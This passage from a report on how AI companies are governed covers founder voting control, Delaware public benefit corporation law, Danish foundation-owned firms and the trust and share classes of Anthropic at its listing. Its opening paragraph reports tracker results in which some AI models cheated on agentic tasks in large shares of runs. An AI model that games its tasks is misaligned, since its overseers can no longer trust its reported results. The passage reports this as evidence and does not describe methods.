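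Tests of the models suggest the same thing. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports large differences in how models behave when they work as agents. In Gray Swan's tests, SpaceX's Grok 4.7 cheated on its tasks in 50.9% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, but its Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 62.8%. The gap between Google's two models, both made under the same founders' control, was larger than the gap between Gemini 4 Neon and Grok.

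### The projects were the founders' choice

Founder control helped all three companies pay for projects that many shareholders would have cut. The money came from profitable businesses or willing investors, and the founders' voting control let them decide how to spend it. Page and Brin spread it across many speculative projects, Zuckerberg put far more into one, and Musk added an AI company he already controlled to SpaceX. None of them had to fund safety research, and the ratings suggest they prioritized it very differently.

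Bebchuk and colleagues' model of private benefits helps to explain why a larger stake doesn't solve this. With 13% of the stock, Zuckerberg would accept up to $6.70 of lost company value for each extra dollar of private benefit, while Musk, with 42%, would accept only about $1.40. Musk therefore has much more reason to avoid wasting shareholders' money, yet his AI business has the worst safety grade of the three. Owning more stock gives a founder more reason to avoid losses to the company, but not to avoid harming outsiders unless the company ends up paying for the harm.

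Three cases are still a poor basis for general conclusions. As with Henry Ford's company, people know about these three because they succeeded. Nobody can observe what Alphabet or Meta would have done with equal votes. Amazon and Microsoft are a rough comparison. Both have one vote per share and also spend heavily on AI data centres. Amazon made very little profit for years while it built its business. Shareholders can evidently be patient when they believe in a plan, so some of the long projects at Alphabet and Meta might have survived without special votes.

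The safety ratings have a similar gap. Of the five American developers in the index, three have controlling founders, and Anthropic and OpenAI limit investors' power in other ways. None has a board that ordinary shareholders can replace, so the index can't show whether such a company would do better or worse.

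## What the law asks of a public benefit corporation

The directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) must consider the purpose written into its charter, no matter who holds the votes. Delaware introduced the form in 2013. Anthropic is a PBC, and so is OpenAI's for-profit company. Founder control alone offers less assurance, because a founder can fund safety research one year and drop it the next.

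### Purpose, balance and report

Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a PBC is a for-profit company whose charter names at least one specific public benefit. The benefit can be a good effect, or a reduction in a bad one, on people, communities or interests other than the company's shareholders. Literary, religious and environmental benefits qualify.

In practice, a specific benefit can be very broad. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's 2021 charter, which committed the company to developing advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". The company later changed the wording, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the purpose as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". A board could cite either version to justify holding back a risky model, or releasing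 it quickly so that a less careful rival doesn't get there first.

Section 365 of the code requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit in the charter. It doesn't assign weights to them. Suppose that delaying a product by six months would cost shareholders $500 million and spare users some harm that nobody can measure in dollars. A board could delay the product or release it on schedule, and in either case could say it had balanced the interests.

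Section 366 requires a PBC to report to its shareholders at least every two years on how well it has served its purpose and the people it affects. The board sets the objectives, chooses the standards for measuring progress and assesses the results. Unless its charter or bylaws require it, the company doesn't have to publish the report or have an outsider check it. By contrast, an outside auditor checks a listed company's financial accounts every year.

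Gadinis (2026) argues that monitoring is the area where Anthropic most needs to improve. Insiders at Enron, Lehman Brothers and FTX knew about their companies' problems well before outsiders did, and protecting directors from the stock market does nothing to get that information out sooner. Gadinis points out that Anthropic warns in its own prospectus that its monitoring does not cover every deployment of its models.

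### Joining and leaving

Delaware originally made it hard for an existing company to become a PBC. Holders of 90% of the shares had to agree, and shareholders who objected had appraisal rights, which let them demand cash for their shares at a value set by a court. Lawmakers later lowered the requirement to two-thirds of the voting stock, the figure in the Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019).

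In 2020 the state removed the special vote and the appraisal rights. A company can now become a PBC through an ordinary charter amendment, which the board proposes and holders of a majority of the voting stock approve. Giving up PBC status, which had also required a two-thirds vote, now follows the same process. A company can still set a higher threshold in its charter.

Shareholders can't start this process themselves, because only the board can propose a charter amendment. Directors who want to keep the PBC status can decline to propose ending it, for as long as shareholders keep them in office.

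### Turning down money

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company may help employees or the public if they expect shareholders to benefit eventually. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, wrote in a passage quoted by JD Supra that directors must make shareholders' welfare their only end and may serve other interests only as a means to it. In practice, directors who want to help others can usually find a business reason that courts will accept. They face more legal risk if they admit that shareholders will never benefit.

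The controlling shareholders of craigslist, a classified-advertising site, came close to admitting this. Craig Newmark, its founder, and James Buckmaster, its chief executive, owned about 71.6% of the company, and eBay had bought the other 28.4% in 2004. According to Quimbee's *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, the two men wanted to run the site as a community service, while eBay wanted it to make a profit. After eBay launched a competing site in 2007, Newmark and Buckmaster used their control of the board to adopt three defences against eBay.

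One defence was a staggered board. The company had three directors, and shareholders could put all their votes behind one candidate. When all three seats were up for election at once, a stake of more than 25% could secure one, so eBay could choose a director. The staggered board prevented this by putting only one seat up each year. The two men also issued new shares on terms that reduced eBay's stake, and adopted a rights plan, or "poison pill", which would heavily dilute any shareholder who bought stock beyond a set limit. Potter Anderson's *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark* reports that the court upheld the staggered board but cancelled the share issue and the rights plan.

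Newmark and Buckmaster had defended the rights plan as a way to preserve craigslist's culture after their deaths. In *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, the judge, Chandler (2010), held that directors of a for-profit company could not use such a plan to protect a strategy that openly rejected making money for shareholders. But Newmark and Buckmaster kept control and could still offer mostly free advertisements. The court only stopped them from using the company's powers against another shareholder to lock in that policy.

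If the PBC form had existed and craigslist had used it, the rights plan would have had a better chance, because the company's charter could have named community service as a purpose. The share issue would probably still have failed, because it favoured Newmark and Buckmaster personally and the PBC statute gives its special protection only to directors without a conflict of interest.

Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022 involved a much larger sum. His offer was so far above the advisers' estimate of the company's value that, Gadinis says in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the directors would have breached their fiduciary duties by refusing it, even if they thought Musk was the wrong person to police a public forum. If Twitter had been a PBC, they could have considered how the sale would affect users and public debate.

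Twitter's board had more choice than Gadinis suggests. While the bid was pending, Gulf Times reported that the directors had wide discretion because Musk's offer was unsolicited, and that price would become the overriding concern only once the company started a sale process. A commentator on Oxford Law Blogs argues that the board had "no legal compulsion" to accept and that its position was secure until the 2024 shareholders' meeting.

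An ordinary board would still have needed a reason connected to shareholders' interests, such as a belief that Twitter was worth more than the $54.20 a share on offer. That belief would have been hard to defend when advisers were saying the opposite. A PBC's directors could have openly objected to the buyer and kept objecting after a sale process began.

Twitter's directors might have sold to Musk even if the company had been a PBC. Bebchuk, Kastiel and Toniolo (2023), in *How Twitter Pushed Stakeholders Under The Bus*, concluded that Twitter's leaders chose to disregard the interests of stakeholders, such as employees, when they negotiated the sale. Twitter had already made public commitments to stakeholders. A PBC charter would have allowed its directors to honour those commitments at shareholders' expense, but a board that wanted the money could still have decided that the price outweighed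 everything else.

PBC directors can also hold back a profitable product. Gadinis quotes a letter in which Anthropic's founders say the company delayed its most capable model until it had built adequate safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors". An ordinary company could probably have done the same, because its directors could have argued that an accident would drive away the banks, insurers and drugmakers that buy its products. PBC directors can delay a product even if that argument is false, so the form matters most when serving the purpose costs shareholders money even in the long run.

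### Only investors can sue

The PBC statute gives the public no way to enforce a company's purpose. Under Section 365, directors owe no duty to people simply because the company's purpose would benefit them. Someone harmed by an AI system may be able to sue the company under other laws, but can't sue its directors for failing to balance the three interests.

Section 367 limits such suits to shareholders who, alone or together, own at least 2% of the company. At a listed company, they need either 2% or $2 million worth of stock, whichever is less, so the $2 million threshold applies at any listed company worth more than $100 million.

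Investors valued Anthropic at close to $1 trillion before its listing, according to ypyl's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO* (2026). At that value, $2 million buys 0.0002% of the company. If the 2% rule applied instead, shareholders would together need to hold $20 billion of stock. SpaceX, which is not a PBC, set its minimum for derivative suits at about $53 billion.

A charity or a wealthy individual worried about AI could afford $2 million of stock, so the plaintiff doesn't have to care about profit. But Delaware's general rules for suits on a company's behalf also require the plaintiff to have owned shares when the directors made the decision, so a campaign group would have to invest before there was a decision to challenge.

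A lawsuit would then have to overcome the statute's safe harbor, which treats directors as having done their duty if they informed themselves, had no conflict of interest, and did not make a decision that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's stock does not by itself count as a conflict, so a director whose shares are worth a fortune can vote for the more profitable option and still qualify for the safe harbor.

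Directors also face little financial risk. Most Delaware companies have a charter clause that shields directors from damages unless they acted disloyally or in bad faith. Under section 365, a director with no conflict of interest who fails to balance the interests has not acted disloyally or in bad faith, unless the charter provides otherwise.

### The first ruling on the balancing duty

A Delaware court first ruled directly on the duties of a PBC's directors in July 2026, according to Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. The case concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students in the United States. Its agreements with its lenders required it to have $17 million in cash by the end of January 2025, and it was running short.

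Two investment funds, Tilden Park and King Street, already owned 25.5% of MPower's stock and had lent the company nearly $109 million. They offered a further $15 million. The day before the deadline, they raised the offer to $20 million but asked for the right to turn the existing debt into shares at a low price. The final price was $2.25 a share, about a seventh of the $15.50 at which MPower had last raised money, in 2021. Converting the debt would give the funds nearly 85% of MPower.

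MPower's board appointed three independent directors to study the deal, and they hired their own lawyers and a financial adviser. Shareholders with more than half of the stock objected and asked for a vote, but the directors approved the deal without one. Besides the right to the shares, the funds received the right to appoint seven directors and veto changes to the company's governing documents.

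Holders of nearly 30% of the stock sued, arguing that the three directors should have searched harder for a better offer. They relied on *Revlon*, a 1986 case that requires directors of ordinary companies to seek the best price when selling control. Cook (2026), in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, held that PBC directors have no such duty, because they must also weigh the public purpose and the people the company affects.

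The shareholders lost because they could not overcome the safe harbor. They conceded that the three directors had no conflict of interest. To show that the directors were uninformed, Cook said, the shareholders would have had to address all three interests, but their complaint dealt only with price. To show that no sensible person would have approved the deal, they would have had to prove that MPower got "nothing whatsoever" in return, but it had received badly needed cash.

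The judge also dismissed the claim against the funds. Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026) explains that the PBC safe harbor is unusual because it treats the directors as having met their duties, so there is no breach that anyone else could have aided.

Morrison Foerster (2026) says the ruling fits the idea of the PBC form as a "sweet pill", a milder poison pill that lets a board reject a high bidder who doesn't support the company's mission. But MPower's directors used the same freedom to hand over control at a low price. Nobody in the case asked whether the deal was good for international students, and Morrison Foerster notes that the words "public benefit" appeared only once in the complaint.

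A better-prepared plaintiff might do better. Cook left open whether courts should look more closely at a PBC's sale of control than at its everyday decisions. His view on price does not bind later courts, because he did not need it to dismiss the case. But so far, no Delaware court has found that a PBC's directors gave its purpose too little weight.

A shareholder who thought an AI company had released a dangerous model for revenue would face the same obstacles. The directors would have minutes showing they had discussed safety, their stockholdings wouldn't count against them, and the revenue would show that the company had got something in return. The suit would probably fail unless a director had a separate conflict of interest.

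### Companies that adopted the form, and one that dropped it

In January 2021 Veeva, which makes software for drug companies, became the first listed company to vote to convert to a PBC. Veeva's *Notice of Special Meeting of Shareholders* required a majority of the total voting power, with abstentions counting against the proposal. Veeva (2021) reported that 99% of the shareholders who voted were in favour, including most of its largest investors.

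The vote shows that large investors don't automatically reject the form. It reveals less about whether they would accept lower profits for a mission. Cooley PubCo (2021) noted that the board could now, at least in theory, make decisions that disfavoured shareholders, but Veeva had told investors to expect continuity. A company representative said in Outsourcing-Pharma's *Veeva Systems converts to a public benefit corporation* (2021) that the new status "aligns with how we already run the company".

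Weil counts nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs that have listed or plan to list soon, including the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade. All of the earlier ones are much smaller than Anthropic and OpenAI, and none is known for turning down a huge sum for the sake of its public purpose.

Ordinary venture capital funds have also backed PBCs, along with investors who had a social aim, according to a study of early-stage investments by the legal scholars Michael Dorff, James Hicks and Steven Davidoff Solomon. The venture funds may have liked the companies' missions. They may also have expected the form to do them little harm, since venture investors usually negotiate board seats and a say over any sale.

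Musk's AI company xAI shows how easily a company can abandon public benefit status. It was formed in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of the form, and had dropped the status by May 2024. CNBC reported the change from state records more than a year later. Musk controlled the company, so he didn't have to persuade independent shareholders. When xAI merged with SpaceX in 2026, its charter had no public purpose for the new owner to respect.

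### What happens when the board changes

Suppose a listed PBC has one vote per share and its directors spend $1 billion a year on safety work that brings in no revenue. An activist fund persuades other shareholders to replace most of the board. The new directors, who have no conflict of interest beyond owning stock, read a report on the likely effects of a cut and then halve the budget. The cut saves $500 million, so it is not waste. The safe harbor would very likely protect them, just as it would have protected the old directors if shareholders had sued over the spending.

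The new board could also propose ending the PBC status, and the shareholders who had just elected it would probably have enough votes to approve that. A lender can gain the same control without winning an election, as the two funds did at MPower. With 85% of the stock and most of the board seats, they could remove the student-lending purpose from the charter.

The PBC form therefore does not protect a mission from whoever controls the board. It is most useful to directors who already care about the mission and expect to keep their seats. They can reject a buyer they distrust, give their real reason and defend the decision in court. Legal permission to disappoint shareholders is of little use to directors who fear losing the next election.

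The people who designed Anthropic combined PBC status with a trust created to elect most of the board. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes becoming a PBC as the company's "first step". OpenAI's for-profit company became a PBC in October 2025, with a nonprofit appointing its directors. Fortune reports that Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor who has studied both companies, argues that this restructuring did not solve OpenAI's underlying governance problem.

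## Companies owned by foundations and trusts

A public purpose in a company's charter does little if the people who choose the directors don't care about it. Many founders in Northern Europe have therefore given that choice to a foundation, a legal body with a board but no owners. Bosch, Ikea and Carlsberg are all owned this way. The foundation's board members normally gain nothing if the company's shares rise, and investors can't vote them out. Foundation-owned firms provide the largest body of evidence on companies controlled by people without a financial stake.

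### The Danish model

According to *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018), foundations control a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest companies. A founder usually sets up the foundation late in life and gives it a controlling stake, which Danish law doesn't let the founder take back. The company keeps its own board and managers, and may sell some of its shares to the public. Super-voting shares often let the foundation keep control with a minority of the stock. The Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) reports that it holds more than 25% of the shares and more than 70% of the votes in the drugmaker Novo Nordisk.

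The founder also writes the foundation's purpose into its charter. The Hempel Foundation, for example, must first secure the future of the Hempel company, and then give from its profits to cultural, scientific and other charitable causes. The company's success is likewise the main mission of most Danish foundations.

Foundation boards generally choose their own new members, though the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences appoints the whole board of the Carlsberg Foundation. Members receive a fixed fee averaging about $13,000 a year, a third of what directors of listed companies get. A government regulator checks that boards follow the law and the foundation's charter but can't interfere in business decisions, and private citizens generally can't sue board members for managing badly.

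Foundation-owned companies in Denmark have been about as profitable as other Danish companies, although standard economic theory predicts that they will do poorly because nobody at the top profits from success or fears dismissal. Thomsen (1996), in *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance*, found that they did slightly better among the 300 largest companies between 1982 and 1992. Some of these comparisons make foundation-owned companies look better than they should, because foreign buyers often take over the most profitable of the other listed companies, which then drop out of the figures. Small foundation-owned firms tend to be less profitable than their rivals, while large ones tend to be more profitable.

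### Stable owners, but no clear gain in investment

Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners*, followed 394 Danish foundation-owned firms from 2003 to 2012 and compared them with about 50,000 other companies, then separately with large companies and with family firms. The table shows how foundation-owned firms differed after adjusting for size, profits and industry. All rows except the first cover only companies that had not made a loss the year before.

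| Measure | Compared with all other companies | Compared with other large companies | Compared with family firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in the largest owner's stake (percentage points) | −3.5 | −2.7 | −2.6 |
| Managers leaving per year | −0.07 | −0.08 | −0.03 |
| Owners' money as a share of assets (percentage points) | +11 | +8 | +6 |
| Long-term investment score (scale of 0 to 1) | +0.02 | −0.03 | No clear difference |

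Foundations were steady owners, and their companies kept debt low. Managers at these companies also stayed longer, which could be a sign of entrenchment. But after a loss, managers left foundation-owned firms at least as often as other companies, and clearly more often than family firms. Families may find it hard to dismiss a relative, a problem foundations usually don't have.

The evidence on investment is much weaker. The investment score combines whether a company reports any research spending, how fast its assets grow and how long they last. Among large companies, the group most like a big technology business, foundation-owned firms scored lower than the others. Most unlisted companies report little about research, so the score may miss some of it, but the result does not support the idea that foundations make large companies invest more.

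Thomsen and colleagues estimate that 30% of foundation-owned firms last beyond 40 years, compared with 10% of other companies. Founders often wait about 30 years before transferring a company to a foundation, so companies that fail early never become foundation-owned. But among companies that reached the age of 30, about 70% of the foundation-owned ones survived to 60, compared with 20% of the others.

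Founders may choose foundation ownership for companies they already expect to last, and Thomsen and colleagues say they can't separate that from the effect of the foundation. They also count a company that disappears in a merger as not surviving. Many foundations have a duty to keep their company, so some of the difference in survival reflects a refusal to sell rather than better management. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) later disclosed in a correction, *Corrigendum*, that nine industrial foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, had helped to fund the research.

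### What makes a foundation board effective

Hansmann and Thomsen looked for differences among the foundations themselves, using 110 Danish companies between 2003 and 2008. They gave each foundation a point for every feature that might help its board to judge the company from a distance:

- no more than two people sit on both boards;
- the foundation and the company have different addresses;
- the foundation controls more than one company;
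- outside investors own some of the company, either privately or through the stock market;
- the charter includes a general charitable purpose.

Each extra point was associated with a return on assets about 1.1 percentage points higher, a large difference when the average return was 5%. Companies that shared no more than two directors with their foundation earned 6.4%, compared with 3.8% for the rest. But returns were highest where a few members of the foundation's board, though no more than a quarter, also sat on the company's board, perhaps because they kept the rest of the foundation's board informed.

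Profitable companies might find it easier to attract investors or pay for a separate office. To check this, Hansmann and Thomsen scored the governance of 84 of the foundations as it was in 1998. Those scores predicted profits in 2003–2008, but profits in 1998 didn't predict later scores. This makes it less likely that profits explain the governance, though a third factor, such as an unusually capable founder, could still explain both. When Hansmann and Thomsen compared each company only with itself over time, the link between governance and profits was no longer reliable. That test is weak because few foundations changed their governance in those years.

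Denmark's foundation-owned banks are a warning about how foundations supervise companies. After a 1988 change in the law, 17 savings associations became companies controlled by foundations, and only six survived to 2009. Some failed in the financial crisis after taking too much risk, and critics partly blamed the foundations for poor supervision. The law had required more than half of each foundation's board to also sit on the bank's board, so the directors were largely supervising themselves. Parliament dropped the rule in 2011.

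Hansmann and Thomsen suspect that motivation matters too. Directors of industrial foundations often describe their job as carrying on the work of an admired founder, whereas the banks had no such founder. This is plausible, but their data can't distinguish it from the simpler explanation that independent boards make better decisions.

### The Hershey Trust's abandoned sale

American examples are rare because a 1969 tax law stops private foundations from controlling more than 20% of a company's votes. The Milton Hershey School Trust is exempt. Milton Hershey, the chocolate maker, created it to support a school for orphans and later gave it his stock. In 2002 the Trust owned about a third of the Hershey Company and had 77% of the votes.

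*Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff, 2008) describes how the trustees tried to sell that stake. More than half of the Trust's wealth was in one company, and the office of Pennsylvania's attorney general, who supervises charities, had reportedly urged them to diversify. When the plan became public in July, Hershey's shares rose from $62.50 to $78.30 in a day.

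Local people feared that a buyer would close factories. The attorney general, who was running for governor, asked a court to stop the sale, and a judge blocked it temporarily. While an appeal was pending, the trustees voted ten to seven to reject every bid. The highest bid, $12.5 billion, came from the chewing-gum maker Wrigley, which had promised to keep the local factories open. Hershey's shares fell to $65 the next day.

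Klick and Sitkoff estimate that blocking Hershey's sale cost the Trust about $850 million and shareholders as a whole about $2.7 billion. They argue that good trustees would already have used their votes to make the company more valuable, so news of a possible sale should not have raised the share price much. But a rival confectioner could save money by combining the two businesses, which the trustees could not do without selling. The jump in price is therefore better evidence of what the Trust gave up than of poor supervision. Hansmann and Thomsen add that Hershey's shares outperformed its industry and the wider market over the four years around the proposed sale.

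The trustees wanted to sell the company to make the school's income safer. This fitted the Trust's mission, because its deed named the school as the beneficiary and didn't require the trustees to keep the company. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey's Trust* notes that Hershey himself had considered selling more than once. It was less clear that the school needed a higher return, since the Trust already earned more than the school spent, and the school had no more pupils in early 2005 than in 1963. Extra billions would have helped children only if the trustees had found a way to spend the money.

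Cancelling the sale protected local jobs, which weren't part of the Trust's mission, but didn't benefit the school or the Trust's income. Even the protection for jobs was limited, since Hershey announced layoffs and a new Mexican factory in 2007. The trustees had no personal stake in a higher price, but they had reason to fear local anger. Their chairman had received death threats and had an armed guard at home. By November, ten of the 17 trustees were leaving, including all seven who had voted to continue with the sale. Pennsylvania also passed a law requiring trustees of charities to consider how their investment decisions affect the local economy.

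### Novo Nordisk's new board

The Novo Nordisk Foundation faced a different choice in 2025. Novo Nordisk, which makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy, was losing ground in the United States to its rival Eli Lilly and to pharmacies selling copies of the drug. BioSpace reported that Novo Nordisk's shares had fallen 36% that year by 21 October. The company had already replaced its chief executive and begun cutting thousands of jobs.

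In its announcement that day, Novo Nordisk (2025) said its board had wanted to add some new skills while keeping continuity, but the Foundation wanted a more extensive change. Chair Helge Lund and six other directors gave up their seats, citing the Foundation's control of the votes. On 14 November, shareholders elected Lars Rebien Sørensen to replace Lund (Novo Nordisk, 2025). Sørensen had run the company until 2016 and already chaired the Foundation.

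The Foundation's main reason was speed. Sørensen told investors that the old board had been too slow to recognise changes in the American market, and the Foundation didn't want to wait for the annual meeting in March. It said it wanted to restore the company's growth, and did not claim that the old board had neglected patients or research. An activist fund could have made much the same case. Growth would also support the Foundation's own income, though the Foundation didn't give that as a reason.

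A patient owner would also have wanted to replace the old board if it had misread the market, so acting quickly isn't necessarily short-termism. The episode shows that a foundation can remove a company's board within weeks, whereas nobody can remove a founder who holds most of the votes. But it also left Sørensen chairing both boards, so he would be judging his own work when the Foundation's board supervised Novo Nordisk. He said that he would stay for two or three years and that the Foundation did not want this arrangement in the long run.

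*Carlsberg-ejers forperson om Rebiens træk* (Kongskov, 2026) reports that Majken Schultz, chair of the Carlsberg Foundation, would never do what Sørensen did. She wants the brewery to understand any "red lines" the foundation has, and she wants suitable advisers ready in case of a crisis.

### What carries over to AI companies

Danish experience weakens the objection that people without a financial stake would be too careless or ignorant to run a competitive AI company. It also suggests that trustees should be largely separate from the company's own board but have enough contact to know what is happening inside the company. An AI company's trustees could follow Schultz's advice and set out in advance which risks would make them intervene. The Hershey case suggests that trustees need protection from political pressure as well as from investors, particularly if a government wants a powerful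 model released or withheld.

The Danish results are much weaker evidence on whether trustees would put safety ahead of profit. A Danish foundation rarely has to choose between its company and its mission, because its main mission is to keep the company successful, and dividends pay for its charity. When Carlsberg sells more beer, the Carlsberg Foundation has more money for science. An AI company's trustees, however, might have to delay its best product for safety reasons. The OpenAI Foundation would then lose some of the value of its OpenAI stock, while the trustees who elect most of Anthropic's board have no financial stake in the company.

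Thomsen and Kavadis (2022), in *Enterprise Foundations*, note recent interest in foundations as a way to protect a company's purpose, but call the research on them limited. The Danish studies measured profits, survival and stability, not how much profit a foundation would give up to prevent harm to outsiders. Draheim and Franke (2017), in *Foundation owned firms*, come slightly closer with a German comparison, which found that foundation-owned firms relied more on labour than similar companies did. This might mean they were kinder to workers, but it could also mean they were less efficient.

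AI developers also differ from most Danish foundation-owned firms in needing vast sums from outside investors. Thomsen and colleagues warn that foundation ownership suits companies with plenty of their own capital and enough cash flow to fund much of their growth. Most of the Danish firms are mature businesses that fit this description.

Danish foundations also usually take over when a founder retires or dies, so their boards can choose new managers without overruling the person who built the company. Anthropic's trustees share power with founders who still run the business and hold just over half the votes on most matters.

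## Anthropic: a trust, a founders' share and public stockholders

Anthropic's trust and its founders between them choose the whole board, which leaves public shareholders almost no say.

Investors still bought more stock than Anthropic had first planned to sell. In its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026), dated 17 November, the company expected to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. The next day it priced a larger offering at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026). When the sale closed on 20 November, Anthropic reported that it had sold 1.127 billion shares for $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026), well above the $75 billion record SpaceX set in June.

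### The trust as Anthropic designed it

In 2023 Anthropic created Class T stock and gave all of it to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body with five trustees. The stock carries no claim on profits but lets the trustees elect and remove some of the directors. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, and eventually three. Anthropic tied these steps to time and the amount of money it raised.

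The trustees have no financial stake in the company, so they lack the personal reason that a director with $50 million of stock has to release a profitable model on time. But they also lose no money if they choose bad directors. In Bebchuk and colleagues' model of private benefits, someone with no stock would give up any amount of company value for the smallest personal gain. The Danish evidence suggests that the model is too pessimistic, at least where the trustees' mission is the company's success.

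According to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, trustees choose their own successors by majority vote, after notifying the board's nominating and governance committee. Terms last one year, and trustees can renew them without limit. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on that committee, so she learns of a new trustee in advance, but the notice doesn't give her a veto.

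The trustees advise Anthropic's board and executives, but their main power is choosing directors. The prospectus explicitly denies them authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

Anthropic has to notify the trust before it takes certain steps. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous LessWrong writer loops, reports that the charter in force shortly before the listing required advance notice of events such as a planned transfer of a sufficiently capable model or a change in ownership of a majority of Anthropic's shares. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article published in Bilanz, goes further and describes the trust as able to block important decisions.

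The two accounts are compatible if the trust blocks decisions through the board. Trustees who learn of a planned transfer can urge their directors to vote against it, and can replace directors who won't. This takes longer than a veto, and it works only if the trust's directors have a majority.

### A majority that lasted a few weeks

The trust's first director, software executive Jay Kreps, joined in 2024, and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings followed in 2025. A new charter gave the trust four of seven seats in February 2026. On 14 April the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis, and Anthropic announced that trust-appointed directors now held a majority of the board.

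Kreps resigned in May. That left three directors the trust had chosen and three others: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, who represented investors with preferred stock. On 7 October, loops noted that the trust still hadn't filled the empty seat. Under the charter at that time, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tied vote unless he had a conflict of interest, so he, Daniela Amodei and Razavi could have outvoted the trust's three directors for more than four months.

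No such split has become public, and the trustees could have ended the problem themselves by appointing someone. But the trust, which exists to hold a majority of the board, in practice gave up that majority just as the company was preparing to list. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, answered "Kinda" when he reviewed whether the trust really elects a majority, as Anthropic had promised it would by September 2027.

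Outsiders have also struggled to tell who appointed which director. When Anthropic announced that Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, was joining the board, it did not mention the trust. Because the other seats were accounted for, loops worked out that he must be a trust appointee.

The trust itself has changed a good deal. Lichtenberg lists four trustees as of late October:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative;
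- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank;
- Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, who joined in June;
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security, and who joined in October.

The fifth position was vacant. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a legal scholar whose background in international affairs Anthropic had praised when announcing his appointment, was no longer listed. Of the original five trustees, only Shah remained.

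The original five trustees included Paul Christiano, a well-known researcher on AI alignment, who left in 2024. None of the current four made a career in that field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, says the trust looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body. That may be enough for picking directors, which mostly requires judging people, but it is less reassuring if the trustees ever have to decide whether the company's own researchers are wrong about a model.

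The same applies to the directors they have picked. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, says that Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee. Narasimhan has useful experience from an industry that has to prove its products are safe before selling them, but he and Liddell will depend on Anthropic's staff to explain the technology.

### Could investors dissolve the trust?

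Critics argued in 2024 that the trust might be powerless. Anthropic's stockholders could apparently overrule it, change its terms or abolish it, and the company had not published the agreement that set out how they could do so. If investors could get rid of the trustees for making an unpopular decision, the trustees would have little reason to make one.

Anthropic itself disclosed in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, and that the required supermajority would rise as the trust gained seats. It described the trust as an experiment and this power as a failsafe in case the design went wrong. It did not publish the percentages. A 60% threshold would have made the trust very weak, because a few large investors could have reached it together, while a 90% threshold would have made it quite strong.

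Jesse Fried, the Harvard law professor who criticised OpenAI's restructuring, sees some merit in the arrangement. Fortune reported in June 2026 on research that rated Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's, with the investors' "kill switch" as the key difference. A trust that nobody can remove could drift from its mission or damage the company for no good reason. That is Fried's concern, while the critics worry that the trust will give in to investors.

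Anthropic's trust has no equivalent of Denmark's foundation regulator and, according to loops, does not have to make any public filings.

The charter that loops read did not contain the kill switch. It let Anthropic convert Class T stock into ordinary shares only if the trust and supermajorities of several other classes of stock agreed. loops concluded that any way of dissolving the trust without its consent must be in the unpublished trust agreement. The charter also mentioned an unpublished "Voting Agreement" that the trust appeared to have joined. loops noted that this agreement might commit the trust to choosing directors in a particular way.

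The Wall Street Journal still described the trust's terms as undisclosed on 22 October 2026, four days before Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly. So for over three years, outsiders had to rely on the company's own account of how strong the trust was.

### Five classes of stock

In September 2026 Anthropic asked its existing shareholders to approve a new share that would give the founders 50.1% of the vote, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026). It had to do this before listing because US exchanges do not let listed companies reduce existing shareholders' votes. When Anthropic listed in November, it had five classes of common stock.

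| Class | Holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other ordinary shareholders | One per share, adding up to 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Same as Class A |
| F | The founders' company (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of seven directors | None |
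| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

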